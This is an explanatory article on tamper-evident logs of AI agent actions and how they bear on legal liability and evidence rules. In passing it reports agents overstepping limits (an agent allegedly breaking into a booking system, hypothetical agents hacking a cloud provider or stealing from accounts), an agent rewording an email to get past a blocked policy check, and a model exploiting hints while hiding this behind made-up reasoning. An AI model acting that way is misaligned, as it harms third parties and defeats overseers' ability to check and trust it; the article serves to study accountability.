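# Tamper-Evident Logs of AI Agent Actions and Legal Liability for Harm

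## What are agent action logs, and who might pay when an AI agent does harm?

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions through other programs with little human input. Its action log records, in time order, the instructions it received, the tools it used, the details it passed to them, any human approval, and the results. Some logs are tamper-evident, meaning a check can reveal later changes to their entries, typically because each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before. Someone with enough access can still alter such a log, but will have trouble hiding the change.

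Legal liability is the obligation to compensate someone else for a loss. When an AI agent causes harm, that obligation may fall on the firm that trained the underlying model, a firm that built or deployed the agent, the person who approved the action, or the user who set the task. If none of them has to pay, the victim bears the loss. Logs matter because many of these disputes depend on what the agent did and on whose instructions. The only detailed record is often stored on the servers of a firm that stands to lose from what it shows.

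Such disputes need not involve large sums. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that someone in Australia wanted a place in a fully booked fitness class and left the job to an AI agent, which allegedly broke into the booking system and took another customer's place. Opinions differ on how well existing law copes. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but experts say US law may not cover AI agents that go rogue. In contrast, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, found in July 2026 that English law can resolve most AI liability disputes without new legislation, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

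### What an AI agent does and what its log holds

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model reads the task and chooses a next step. If that step requires acting outside the model, the model writes a request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, the details the tool needs, such as a recipient and a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses another step, until the task is finished or something stops the loop. The tool may be a web search, a database or a payment service. Some agents can use a whole computer with a browser, clicking and typing much as a person would.

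The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an AI agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to reach a goal. An agent that can make payments has a large action-space even if a person confirms each payment, while one that can only read a database has a small action-space even if nobody supervises it.

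Engineers can also use the loop to record what an agent does, since the model's requests pass to the tools through software that can log them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs. Aegis records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision to allow or block the call. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

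The entry below is invented. A payroll bureau uses an AI agent to send its clients their employees' payslips, and the agent has attached the wrong file.

| Field | Recorded content |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:07:20 UTC |
| Instruction | "Send Harlow Dental its October payslips" (user: J. Ortiz) |
| Tool | send_email |
| Arguments | to: Harlow Dental, accounts office; attachment: payslips_october_all_clients.pdf |
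| Approval | request shown to M. Chen at 14:07:15; approved at 14:07:19 |
| Result | accepted by the mail server at 14:07:21 |

Real entries usually include identifiers as well. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines names for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when one AI agent hands work to another, the entry also name the calling and receiving agents and link the task to the one that prompted it. Sharif (2026) proposes a common format in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The format would require fields for identity, type of action, outcome and level of trust. A separate IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argues that existing records often capture isolated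 events and lose the connection between what the user wanted, what someone authorised and what the software did.

Which fields a log contains matters more than how many entries it has. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database call logged without its query or the data it returned, which tells an auditor little more than that the call took place. They also prove that if every relevant entry omits a field that a machine-checkable rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the AI agent complied. Suppose the payroll bureau requires approval before any payslip goes out. If the log has no approval field, its entries can't show whether the AI agent broke that rule on 3 November, however many there are.

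More detailed logs also have drawbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers of AI agents to log reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working out what to do, including the plans it rejected. That text may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log can hold the full task, the intermediate reasoning and personal data that the agent retrieved, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

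### The people and firms involved

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) has the fullest list of who might be liable, with seven categories. This discussion paper reports the views of more than twenty Singapore lawyers, academics, officials and industry representatives, who met between March and May 2026 and looked mainly at civil claims under Singapore law.

| Role | What it does | What it mainly controls |
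|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the underlying model | Training data and method, safety tests, the model's built-in limits |
| Tooling provider | Supplies the tools that the AI agent calls | The tool's code, access controls and rate limits |
| Platform provider | Supplies a platform for building AI agents | Terms of use, what the platform hosts, its security |
| System provider | Builds the AI agent from a model and tools | Standing instructions, choice of tools, features for approval and monitoring |
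| Deployer | Puts the AI agent to work for its own purposes | Permissions, choice of task, procedures for human oversight |
| User | Gives the AI agent its task | The instruction, and whatever monitoring and approval the design allows |
| Third party | Suffers the effects of someone else's AI agent | Very little beyond seeking a remedy |

IMDA describes these roles as archetypes, not watertight legal definitions. One firm can fill several of them, as when a developer sells a finished product directly to consumers. A working document attached to the paper divides the roles further, listing the firm that provides the software for coordinating long workflows separately from the firm that operates it. Axios adds the cloud provider that hosts the model, and notes that open-source models make responsibility even harder to allocate, since a business can build an AI agent on a model that one organisation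 released and another hosts.

Almost every row of the table could be relevant to the payroll email. Ortiz's instruction looks clear enough, though it did not name a file. The model chose the wrong attachment, which may reflect a weakness the developer knew about. The bureau, as deployer, gave the AI agent access to a folder containing every client's payslips. The email tool carried out the AI agent's command exactly. The system provider designed the approval screen, and the entry does not record whether that screen showed the attachment's name.

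Chen's part needs a separate role, the approver, who authorises a particular action or batch of actions before it takes effect. IMDA's list has no such category. It puts approving proposed actions under the user's control and setting oversight procedures under the deployer's. The approver may be the user, such as someone confirming a purchase proposed by their own assistant, or an employee of the deployer who didn't write the instruction, like Chen.

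Some actions have no approver. IMDA's governance framework describes four arrangements, ranging from a person reviewing every action to the AI agent needing no approval, with people at most auditing its work afterwards. One approval can also cover many later actions. In CodeBuddy, a coding system from the Chinese company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for a session by default, while permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) is permanent for that project or command. If a log records only "approved", a reader therefore can't tell whether a person looked at this action or at a similar one some weeks earlier.

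### The legal ideas in brief

Suppose an employee of another client of the bureau loses money to a fraudster who obtained the leaked bank details. Leaving aside data-protection statutes, the employee would probably sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care when the law requires it.

The claim requires a duty of care, which is an obligation to take care towards people in the claimant's position. The employee has no contract with the bureau, let alone with the developer, and members of IMDA's group doubted that a system provider's relationship with strangers is always close enough for a duty to exist. The claim also requires a breach, which means falling below the standard of a reasonable person or firm in the defendant's position, for instance by giving the AI agent unrestricted access to every client's files. Finally, the breach must have caused the harm,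 and courts generally ask whether the harm would have happened without it. If Chen would have clicked "approve" whatever the screen displayed, a badly designed screen did not cause the leak.

Foreseeability limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated. Usually, the type of harm must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. In IMDA's example, a company that deploys an AI agent to trade may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can certainly foresee financial loss. Arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's actions is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds, although the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from how it happened.

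In a civil case, the claimant normally bears the burden of proof, which means persuading the court that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence on any part is evenly balanced, the claimant loses. An employee who cannot find out which firm's choices led to the wrong attachment may therefore lose, even if one of those firms was plainly careless.

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault but must still show that the defendant, or a defect for which the defendant is responsible, caused the harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Product liability is a form of strict liability for damage from defective products, and what it covers depends on what counts as a product. In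 England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover an AI system that is purely software, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers AI systems that firms place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Contracts can shift losses among the firms and users who sign them, and firms with more bargaining power often use them to disclaim responsibility. But a contract ordinarily binds only its parties, so the bureau and its system provider can agree on which of them ultimately pays, but their agreement doesn't take away the employee's claim.

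### Two problems, and two ways for a log to matter

IMDA's group identified two reasons why blame is hard to assign. First, even when all the facts are known, people may disagree about who is at fault or how several parties should share the loss. Second, establishing the facts may cost too much, take too long or run into trade secrets. The members disagreed about how serious the second problem is. Some thought it was familiar and expected courts to manage it case by case, while others thought AI agents were exceptional.

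Logs help mainly with the problem of evidence. The payroll entry can show which file went out, who gave the instruction and that Chen took four seconds to approve it. More logging will not settle whether four seconds was careless, or whether the bureau should have expected careful reading from someone who handles such requests all day, because those are questions about standards. In IMDA's own test case, a personal assistant hacks a cloud provider while its user sleeps. The members were given the facts and still disagreed over who should bear the loss.

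Logs also provide only part of the evidence. A log of tool calls will not show what in a model's training made it pick the wrong file, and some members of the group thought it close to impossible for a claimant to find that out. Sometimes a court may not need to know. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light, where a court could reasonably infer fault from the circumstances without the underlying data.

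A log's effect on the parties also depends on the legal rules around it. Under existing rules, a log is evidence. It makes some facts easier to prove and some accounts harder to maintain, and the ordinary law of negligence or product liability then determines who pays. The law firm A&O Shearman, writing about the UK taskforce's statement, expects evidence and causation to be central to AI disputes and lists record-keeping among the practical safeguards. The Law Gazette reports that the taskforce warns of "liability gaps" where claimants struggle to prove causation in decisions that autonomous systems make.

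Lawmakers can also require logs, as the EU's AI Act does by requiring high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. They can create a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it, so that a firm without a log would have to show that its AI agent did not cause the harm. Or they could protect firms that keep good logs, perhaps by capping what they owe. IMDA's group raised record-keeping requirements and presumptions as ways to help claimants who cannot see inside the system, especially users and third parties, but left the feasibility of both for further study.

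If the payroll bureau never kept a log and had no duty to keep one, ordinary rules may leave the employee unable to prove the case, and the bureau better off for having recorded nothing. Under a presumption, the missing log would count against the bureau. A liability cap for firms that keep logs would affect more than proof. The employee might prove every fact and still recover only part of the loss, because the legislature had already decided that the bureau should not have to bear all of it.

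## What does a tamper-evident log prove, and what does it leave open?

Suppose the payroll bureau produces its action log in court, and the entry for 3 November names a different attachment, payslips_october_harlow.pdf. If the entry is accurate, the AI agent sent the correct file and the leak came from somewhere else. With an ordinary log, the employee can't tell whether the entry has been changed, since anyone who can edit the database can change a file name without leaving a trace. Tamper-evident logs use a few standard cryptographic tools to make such changes detectable.

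### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function is a public formula that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for these logs, produces 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives one that looks unrelated. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that finding two different inputs with the same hash should be infeasible.

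In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The permission system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes each row's hash from the previous row's hash, a sequence number and the row's own content. To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the first row onwards and reports the first mismatch.

Here is the payroll email again, this time as a chain of four entries. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

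| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ortiz: "Send Harlow Dental its October payslips" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | AI agent asks to email payslips_october_all_clients.pdf to Harlow Dental | 7c1e | b94d |
| 3 | Chen approves the request | b94d | 2fa0 |
| 4 | Mail server accepts the email | 2fa0 | e583 |

Someone at the bureau now changes the attachment in entry 2 to payslips_october_harlow.pdf. The hash of entry 2 becomes 61c8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b94d, so the check fails there.

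The editor can fix the mismatch by recomputing the later hashes. Writing 61c8 into entry 3 changes that entry's own hash to d07b, and writing d07b into entry 4 changes the final hash to 95ae. Every link now matches. The formula is public and uses no secret, so a computer can quickly redo even a long chain. If the bureau holds the only copy, nothing inside the rebuilt log distinguishes it from the original.

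The bureau cannot edit any part of the log without changing the final hash, because each hash depends on everything before it. Anyone outside the bureau who noted the final hash, e583, on 3 November can therefore show that the log in court is not the log as it stood that day. That note is a checkpoint, a short cryptographic summary of a log at a given moment, held by another party.

A chain without checkpoints can also miss an edit to its final entry, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed every edit except the one to the final entry.

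### Signatures and checkpoints

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the bureau signs its entries, an intruder without the key can't rebuild the chain. Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Signed logs rank highest because a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. This ranking suits a dispute about an intruder better than one about the log's owner, because the bureau has its own key and can sign a rebuilt chain.

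Researchers have made different assumptions about whom a log needs protection from. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), hash chaining began with Haber and Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, applied it to logs on a machine that an attacker might take over. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the starting secret key. After every entry, the logging machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and erases the old one, so an attacker who breaks in at noon can't forge the morning's entries. In an earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, they acknowledged that nothing protects entries that the machine writes after the attacker takes control, and that cryptography can help to detect deletions but can't prevent them.

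*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) places even less trust in the party that keeps the log, which may be dishonest from the start. This is closer to the position of a firm that logs its own AI agent and may later have to defend itself with that log. The logger must issue a signed summary each time it adds an entry, and outside auditors demand proof that each new summary is consistent with the earlier ones. The design depends on that auditing, because "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected."

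Outside checkpoints also help detect forks, in which a firm keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people. Each version can be consistent on its own. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a chain without checkpoints detected none of these forks, while comparison with an outside checkpoint detected all of them.

The holder of the checkpoint could be a customer, an auditor, a timestamping service or a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain for disputes between organisations, because the other arrangements they compare require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. This reasoning also applies to the employee in the payroll case, who had no dealings with the bureau and so no chance to agree on anything. Instead of using a blockchain, the bureau could email a hash each day to a few of its clients, who would then hold copies it can't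 change.

A checkpoint fixes only the entries before it, so timing also matters. If the bureau sends one every midnight and learns of the leak at 14:10, it has nearly ten hours to rewrite the afternoon's entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that at one event per second, a checkpoint after every 100 entries leaves a gap of 100 seconds, and one after every 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes. They also point out that a firm might delay its checkpoints on purpose, which nobody will notice unless someone is watching for them.

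A checkpoint also contains none of the log's content. If the bureau loses the log and has no copy, the checkpoint proves that a log existed and little else. The aiAuthZ system deliberately erases details when they pass their retention date but keeps their hashes and the record of each decision, so the chain still passes its checks. This protects personal data, but an intact chain may then contain nothing readable on the point in dispute.

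### Merkle trees

To connect one entry to a later checkpoint in a simple chain, an auditor has to work through everything in between. A Merkle tree reduces this work. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains at the top. That top hash can serve as the checkpoint.

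In the payroll log, the software would combine the hashes of entries 1 and 2, combine those of entries 3 and 4, and hash the two results together to produce the top hash. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the bureau hands over the entry, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The employee's expert uses these to recompute the top hash and compares it with the checkpoint.

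A log of four entries needs a proof of two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For *n* entries, where *n* is a power of two, the proof contains log₂ *n* hashes. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach report that, for a log of 80 million events, a classic chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that one event was present, whereas their tree needed a proof of about 3 kilobytes.

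This is useful in litigation because the bureau can prove that one entry is genuine without handing over its other clients' payroll data. But the proof covers only the entry the bureau chose to disclose. It does not show that the log has no other relevant entries, let alone that the log contains everything the AI agent did.

### Speed and storage

None of this takes much computing power. Recording an event with every protection in *Agent Flight Recorder* took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 20 for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software was preparing a checkpoint. Each event used 512 bytes instead of 272, so a million entries would fill about half a gigabyte. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports about 44,600 chained events per second on a single processor core, which is 93 times slower than adding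 items to an unprotected list in memory but far faster than any AI agent works. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis delayed 99% of tool calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, including the policy check.

Publishing the checkpoints can cost more than making them, depending on where they are published. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events, at one checkpoint per 100 events, would cost $6,885 directly on the Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

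Most of these measurements come from artificial workloads, and the real traces that Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed contained only 38 events. Still, the figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor for speed to be a good reason not to keep a tamper-evident log.

### A log can be unaltered and still incomplete

A hash chain protects a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them, but it doesn't ensure completeness, meaning that the log contains every relevant action. If the payroll bureau's software never records an email, the next entry links to the last recorded one, and the chain still passes every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals, since the recorder has nothing to protect when an action bypasses it. A chain also can't establish that an entry was true when the software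 wrote it.

An AI agent runs on software called a harness, which passes the model's requests to its tools and usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness whose log contained 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

Logs can also have gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used coding system, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that 19 of 28 runs with one model had lost replies, either for this reason or because a call contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The logs look complete despite these gaps. SWE-agent had refused to run the missing calls, so the gaps matter less than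 an unrecorded payment or email would. But a court might well want to know what an AI agent attempted before the action that caused harm.

Careful reading of a log cannot reliably replace checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues gave original and altered logs to AI models and human volunteers. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs as altered and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. The human panel flagged 37% of the altered logs. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and a forensic expert with more time might do better.

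The outside log performed much better. In a test where the researchers fixed every rule in advance, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It needed about as much storage as the records it checked, or 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers kept it. It can't confirm the prompts that the harness itself writes. For the last tool result of a run, it records the program's exit code, which usually indicates success or failure, but not the program's output. Few firms are likely to have such a log now. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for building AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software.

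Whether a log is complete also depends on what the parties dispute. Nian and colleagues describe an AI agent that drafts an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent then changes the wording and gets a person to approve the second version. A log with only the final email and its approval makes this look like routine work. They therefore treat the integrity of the evidence as one of five requirements for a useful audit. An auditor must also be able to recover the actions, see their context, check them against a policy and trace who was responsible.

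Some of the relevant events happen long before the AI agent starts work. Ojewale and colleagues (2026) propose a tamper-evident record of a model's training, testing and deployment in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. The record would include who approved each step and who waived a requirement. If the developer knew that its model tended to confuse similar file names and released it anyway, the evidence would be in such a record, not in the bureau's action log.

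### Why a firm's own log cannot prove that nothing went wrong

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a proof based on missing entries. Suppose a firm claims that its AI agent sent no email without permission in March. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with permission, and the log lists them. In another, it also sent a third without permission, and the log omits it. The two logs are identical, so the log alone can't show whether the firm's claim is true.

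Any rule for judging the claim from this log alone must return the same result in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the history without it, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable". Signatures, chains and checkpoints don't change this, because the firm would sign, chain and deposit the same two entries either way.

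Disproving the claim is much easier. One email that the AI agent definitely sent is enough, provided the record of permissions is complete and none of them covers that email. Other records may be missing, but nothing in them could make the email compliant. To support the claim, an auditor has to rule out every unrecorded violation. One way is to use an independent record, which is a record of the same actions written by a system that the audited party does not control. A mail gateway could supply one, but it would be enough only if the AI agent had no other way of sending email.

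The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent systems record accurately. A firm has little reason to invent a violation by its own AI agent. But the first assumption is less reliable when several firms are blaming each other, because a false entry about what a supplier's tool did might shift the loss to another firm.

The proof also requires a rule that is never wrong, which is a higher standard than the civil court's test of what is more likely than not. A judge might reasonably accept the bureau's log as sufficient if the software records every email by default and nobody had a motive to interfere with it. But the judge would then be relying on the bureau's software and staff, and a hash chain would add no evidence that the log is complete.

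### Confirmation and permission in the email case

Zhao and colleagues apply this reasoning to a made-up teaching example, without running an AI agent. In the example, a firm uses an AI agent to summarise documents from a folder and email them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", which is too vague to check. Before looking at any records, the auditor needs to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

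The revised claim covers every email with an attachment that the AI agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The policy requires a grant for each one, which is a permission issued by an authorization server, a separate system that controls what software may do. Here the grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. The AI agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log. The auditor finds the evidence in five different states.

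| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the AI agent's settings, which allow email to any address and include an approval step | Undecidable, since settings don't show what the AI agent sent |
| B | One email on which all three logs agree, with a grant that a person approved three seconds before sending | That email complied; the rest of March still needs checking |
| C | One email to a press address, with a confirmation in the chat interface but no grant in a complete server log | The email broke the policy, so the claim about March is false |
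| D | One email with no grant in the AI agent's log; the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving data | Undecidable for that email; losing the log is a separate failing |
| E | A signed and chained log that passes its checks and lists three emails; the gateway shows four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state E, the AI agent may have sent the extra email by an unrecorded route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway that recorded which program had connected to it could show which explanation is right, but without that record an auditor could only guess that the AI agent was responsible.

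State C depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. The chat interface recorded that someone using the account of a user called Alvarez confirmed the email, but the AI agent's own software wrote that record and no other system corroborates it. The grant would have come from the authorization server and covered only the named recipient and a file with the same hash as the approved attachment. If the attachment changed after the approval, its hash would no longer match and the grant would not cover the email. A current IETF draft similarly states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

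An action can break this policy and still be what the user wanted. Alvarez may have read the email and wanted it to go to the press. Zhao and colleagues say that their verdict concerns the firm's policy, not who is legally responsible.

Chen's approval in the payroll log is the same kind of confirmation, with no record of what the screen showed. A grant containing the hash of payslips_october_all_clients.pdf would show that the approval covered that exact file, but not that Chen had noticed what was in it.

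The three logs in this example are independent only in a limited sense, because different teams run them but a single firm owns them all. That may satisfy an internal auditor. But a victim who sues the firm faces a defendant that controls all three logs, and would do better with an outside record, such as the copy of the email on Harlow Dental's own mail server. The company that hosts the model may also have useful records. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and each matched their outside log byte for byte. Those copies show what the model requested, but not what the tools then did. A provider that also trained the model may itself be a defendant, in which case its records are no more independent than the bureau's.

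### What reasoning traces can show

A complete and unaltered log of the payroll email still wouldn't show why the AI agent chose the wrong file. Even the model's reasoning trace, the obvious place to look, may leave out what determined the choice.

In April 2025 Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. For a more worrying group of hints, including one that described unauthorised access to the answer, the figure was 41%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Anthropic also trained the model in settings that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2%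 of the time. The reasoning often contained a made-up justification for the wrong answer instead.

These were artificial quizzes, and the model is now well behind current models. Anthropic also notes that the questions were easy enough for the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. The trace may be more informative on harder tasks, where the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer.

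An AI agent's conclusion may also contradict its stated reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used a poker simulator in which every decision has a known reference action, and checked separately whether an agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action followed from its conclusion. The weak point was the step from reasoning to conclusion. In about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, the model estimated the inputs correctly and restated its rule, then reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule. Nearly all of these mistakes were on the cautious side, and telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Poker is a narrow test, but someone reading such a trace after an accident could find correct facts and a sensible rule that do not explain what the agent did. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026)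 likewise cites evidence that an AI agent's stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications after the fact.

Reasoning traces are still worth having. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In separate work, OpenAI found that current models struggle to control what appears in their reasoning, even when told that someone is monitoring it, so deliberate concealment is less of a worry for now than simple omission.

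These findings are compatible if a remark's presence in a trace is stronger evidence than its absence. If the payroll agent's trace includes a remark that the file covers all clients, the bureau could hardly argue that monitoring would have given it nothing to notice. If other clients never come up in the trace, it's much harder to conclude anything, because the model may have used that information without writing it down. Chaining the trace into the log would prove that the text hasn't changed since the software recorded it, but not that it describes the real cause.

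The deployer may not have the full reasoning trace anyway. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models gave users only summaries as of May 2026. Anthropic's could return the full text or a model-written summary, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes reasoning traces altogether, arguing that they vary between models and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid logging them. If the bureau's AI agent ran on a model that returned only a summary, the employee would have to seek the original text from the model's provider, which might not have kept it.

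## Will a court admit the log and rely on it?

Suppose the employee sues the payroll bureau in a US federal court, and the bureau offers its action log in its defence. The judge first decides whether the log is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it. The log has to satisfy the rules on relevance, authenticity and hearsay, and in some cases a test of reliability. If the judge admits it, the jury decides how far to believe it, which lawyers call its weight.

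Relevance is rarely a problem. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and an entry that names the attachment clearly does.

### Authenticity

Evidence is authentic if it is what the party offering it says it is, in this case the bureau's log for 3 November. Under Rule 901(a), the bureau needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the log authentic, and someone who knows the system can usually provide that by testifying.

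A party can also authenticate the log under Rule 901(b)(9), with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The bureau's engineer might explain that its software intercepts each tool call and writes an entry before the call runs. Few parties seem to use this rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, found only nineteen federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under it. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in just two of them.

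The essay also criticises the rule for mixing up authenticity with accuracy. A federal court in Mississippi, for instance, held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy. An action log is a similar automatic record, so if the bureau's engineer certifies only where the file came from, the employee's lawyer may raise the same objection.

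Since 2017, two further rules have let a party replace the live witness with a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if "a process of digital identification" authenticates the copy, usually by comparing hashes. Under both rules, the bureau must give the employee notice and let them inspect the record and the certificate, so that they have a fair chance to challenge them.

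A matching hash is therefore enough for Rule 902(14), but it shows only that the copy is the same as the log it was taken from. Suppose the bureau's expert copies the log from the server and hashes both versions. The hashes would match even if someone had rewritten the server's log the night before, and only an outside checkpoint would reveal that. Even with a checkpoint, the entry could be false or the log incomplete.

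According to the original note to Rule 902(13), a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". A report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, quotes this note.

Courts have little experience with more elaborate cryptographic proof. Rewald and Simon write that courts have yet to adequately test whether signed labels that record a digital file's history meet admissibility requirements. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reproduced their article in its papers for May 2026.

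The employee might instead allege that the bureau invented the log. The committee's working draft of Rule 901(c) covers claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate evidence, including text. The party making the claim would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) says the committee's reporter has suggested a list of warning signs that includes inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and gaps in the chain of custody. A checkpoint would help the bureau answer such a challenge. But the draft would not cover a staff member who changed the file name by hand, which is the easier way to falsify a log.

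### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so an entry that software writes by itself is generally not hearsay.

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit made this distinction in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The case concerned a Google Earth image with a marker showing where border agents had arrested a man. The program had placed the marker automatically from GPS coordinates, so the court held that no person had asserted anything. The marker would have been hearsay if someone had placed and labelled it by hand.

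An action log mixes both kinds of content, so a court has to look at each part separately.

| Part of the payroll log | Where it comes from | Is it hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the email; the mail server's response | Software | Generally not, since no person asserts anything |
| The request to send a particular file | The AI agent | Not if a party offers it to show what the AI agent did; the request is itself the act in dispute |
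| "Send Harlow Dental its October payslips" | Ortiz | Not if a party offers it to show what instruction the AI agent received |
| Chen's click on "approve" | Chen | Probably not if a party offers it only to show that Chen gave permission |
| A note from Chen: "Opened the file, Harlow staff only" | Chen | Yes, if the bureau offers it to prove that Chen opened the file or what it contained |

The bureau could still try to get Chen's note admitted under Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. It would have to show that someone with knowledge made the note at or near the time of the events it describes, that the bureau kept it in the course of its regular activity, and that making such notes was a regular practice. The employee could then try to show that the source or the circumstances make the note untrustworthy.

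A note that Chen wrote after the leak would be harder to admit. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation. An approval note that staff write every time, before anyone knows of a problem, is much easier to admit than an incident report.

The hearsay rule mostly constrains the bureau. If the employee offers the same note against the bureau, it is not hearsay under Rule 801(d)(2), because Chen worked for the bureau and was writing about the job. The employee can therefore use damaging remarks in the log, even though the bureau could not use favourable ones.

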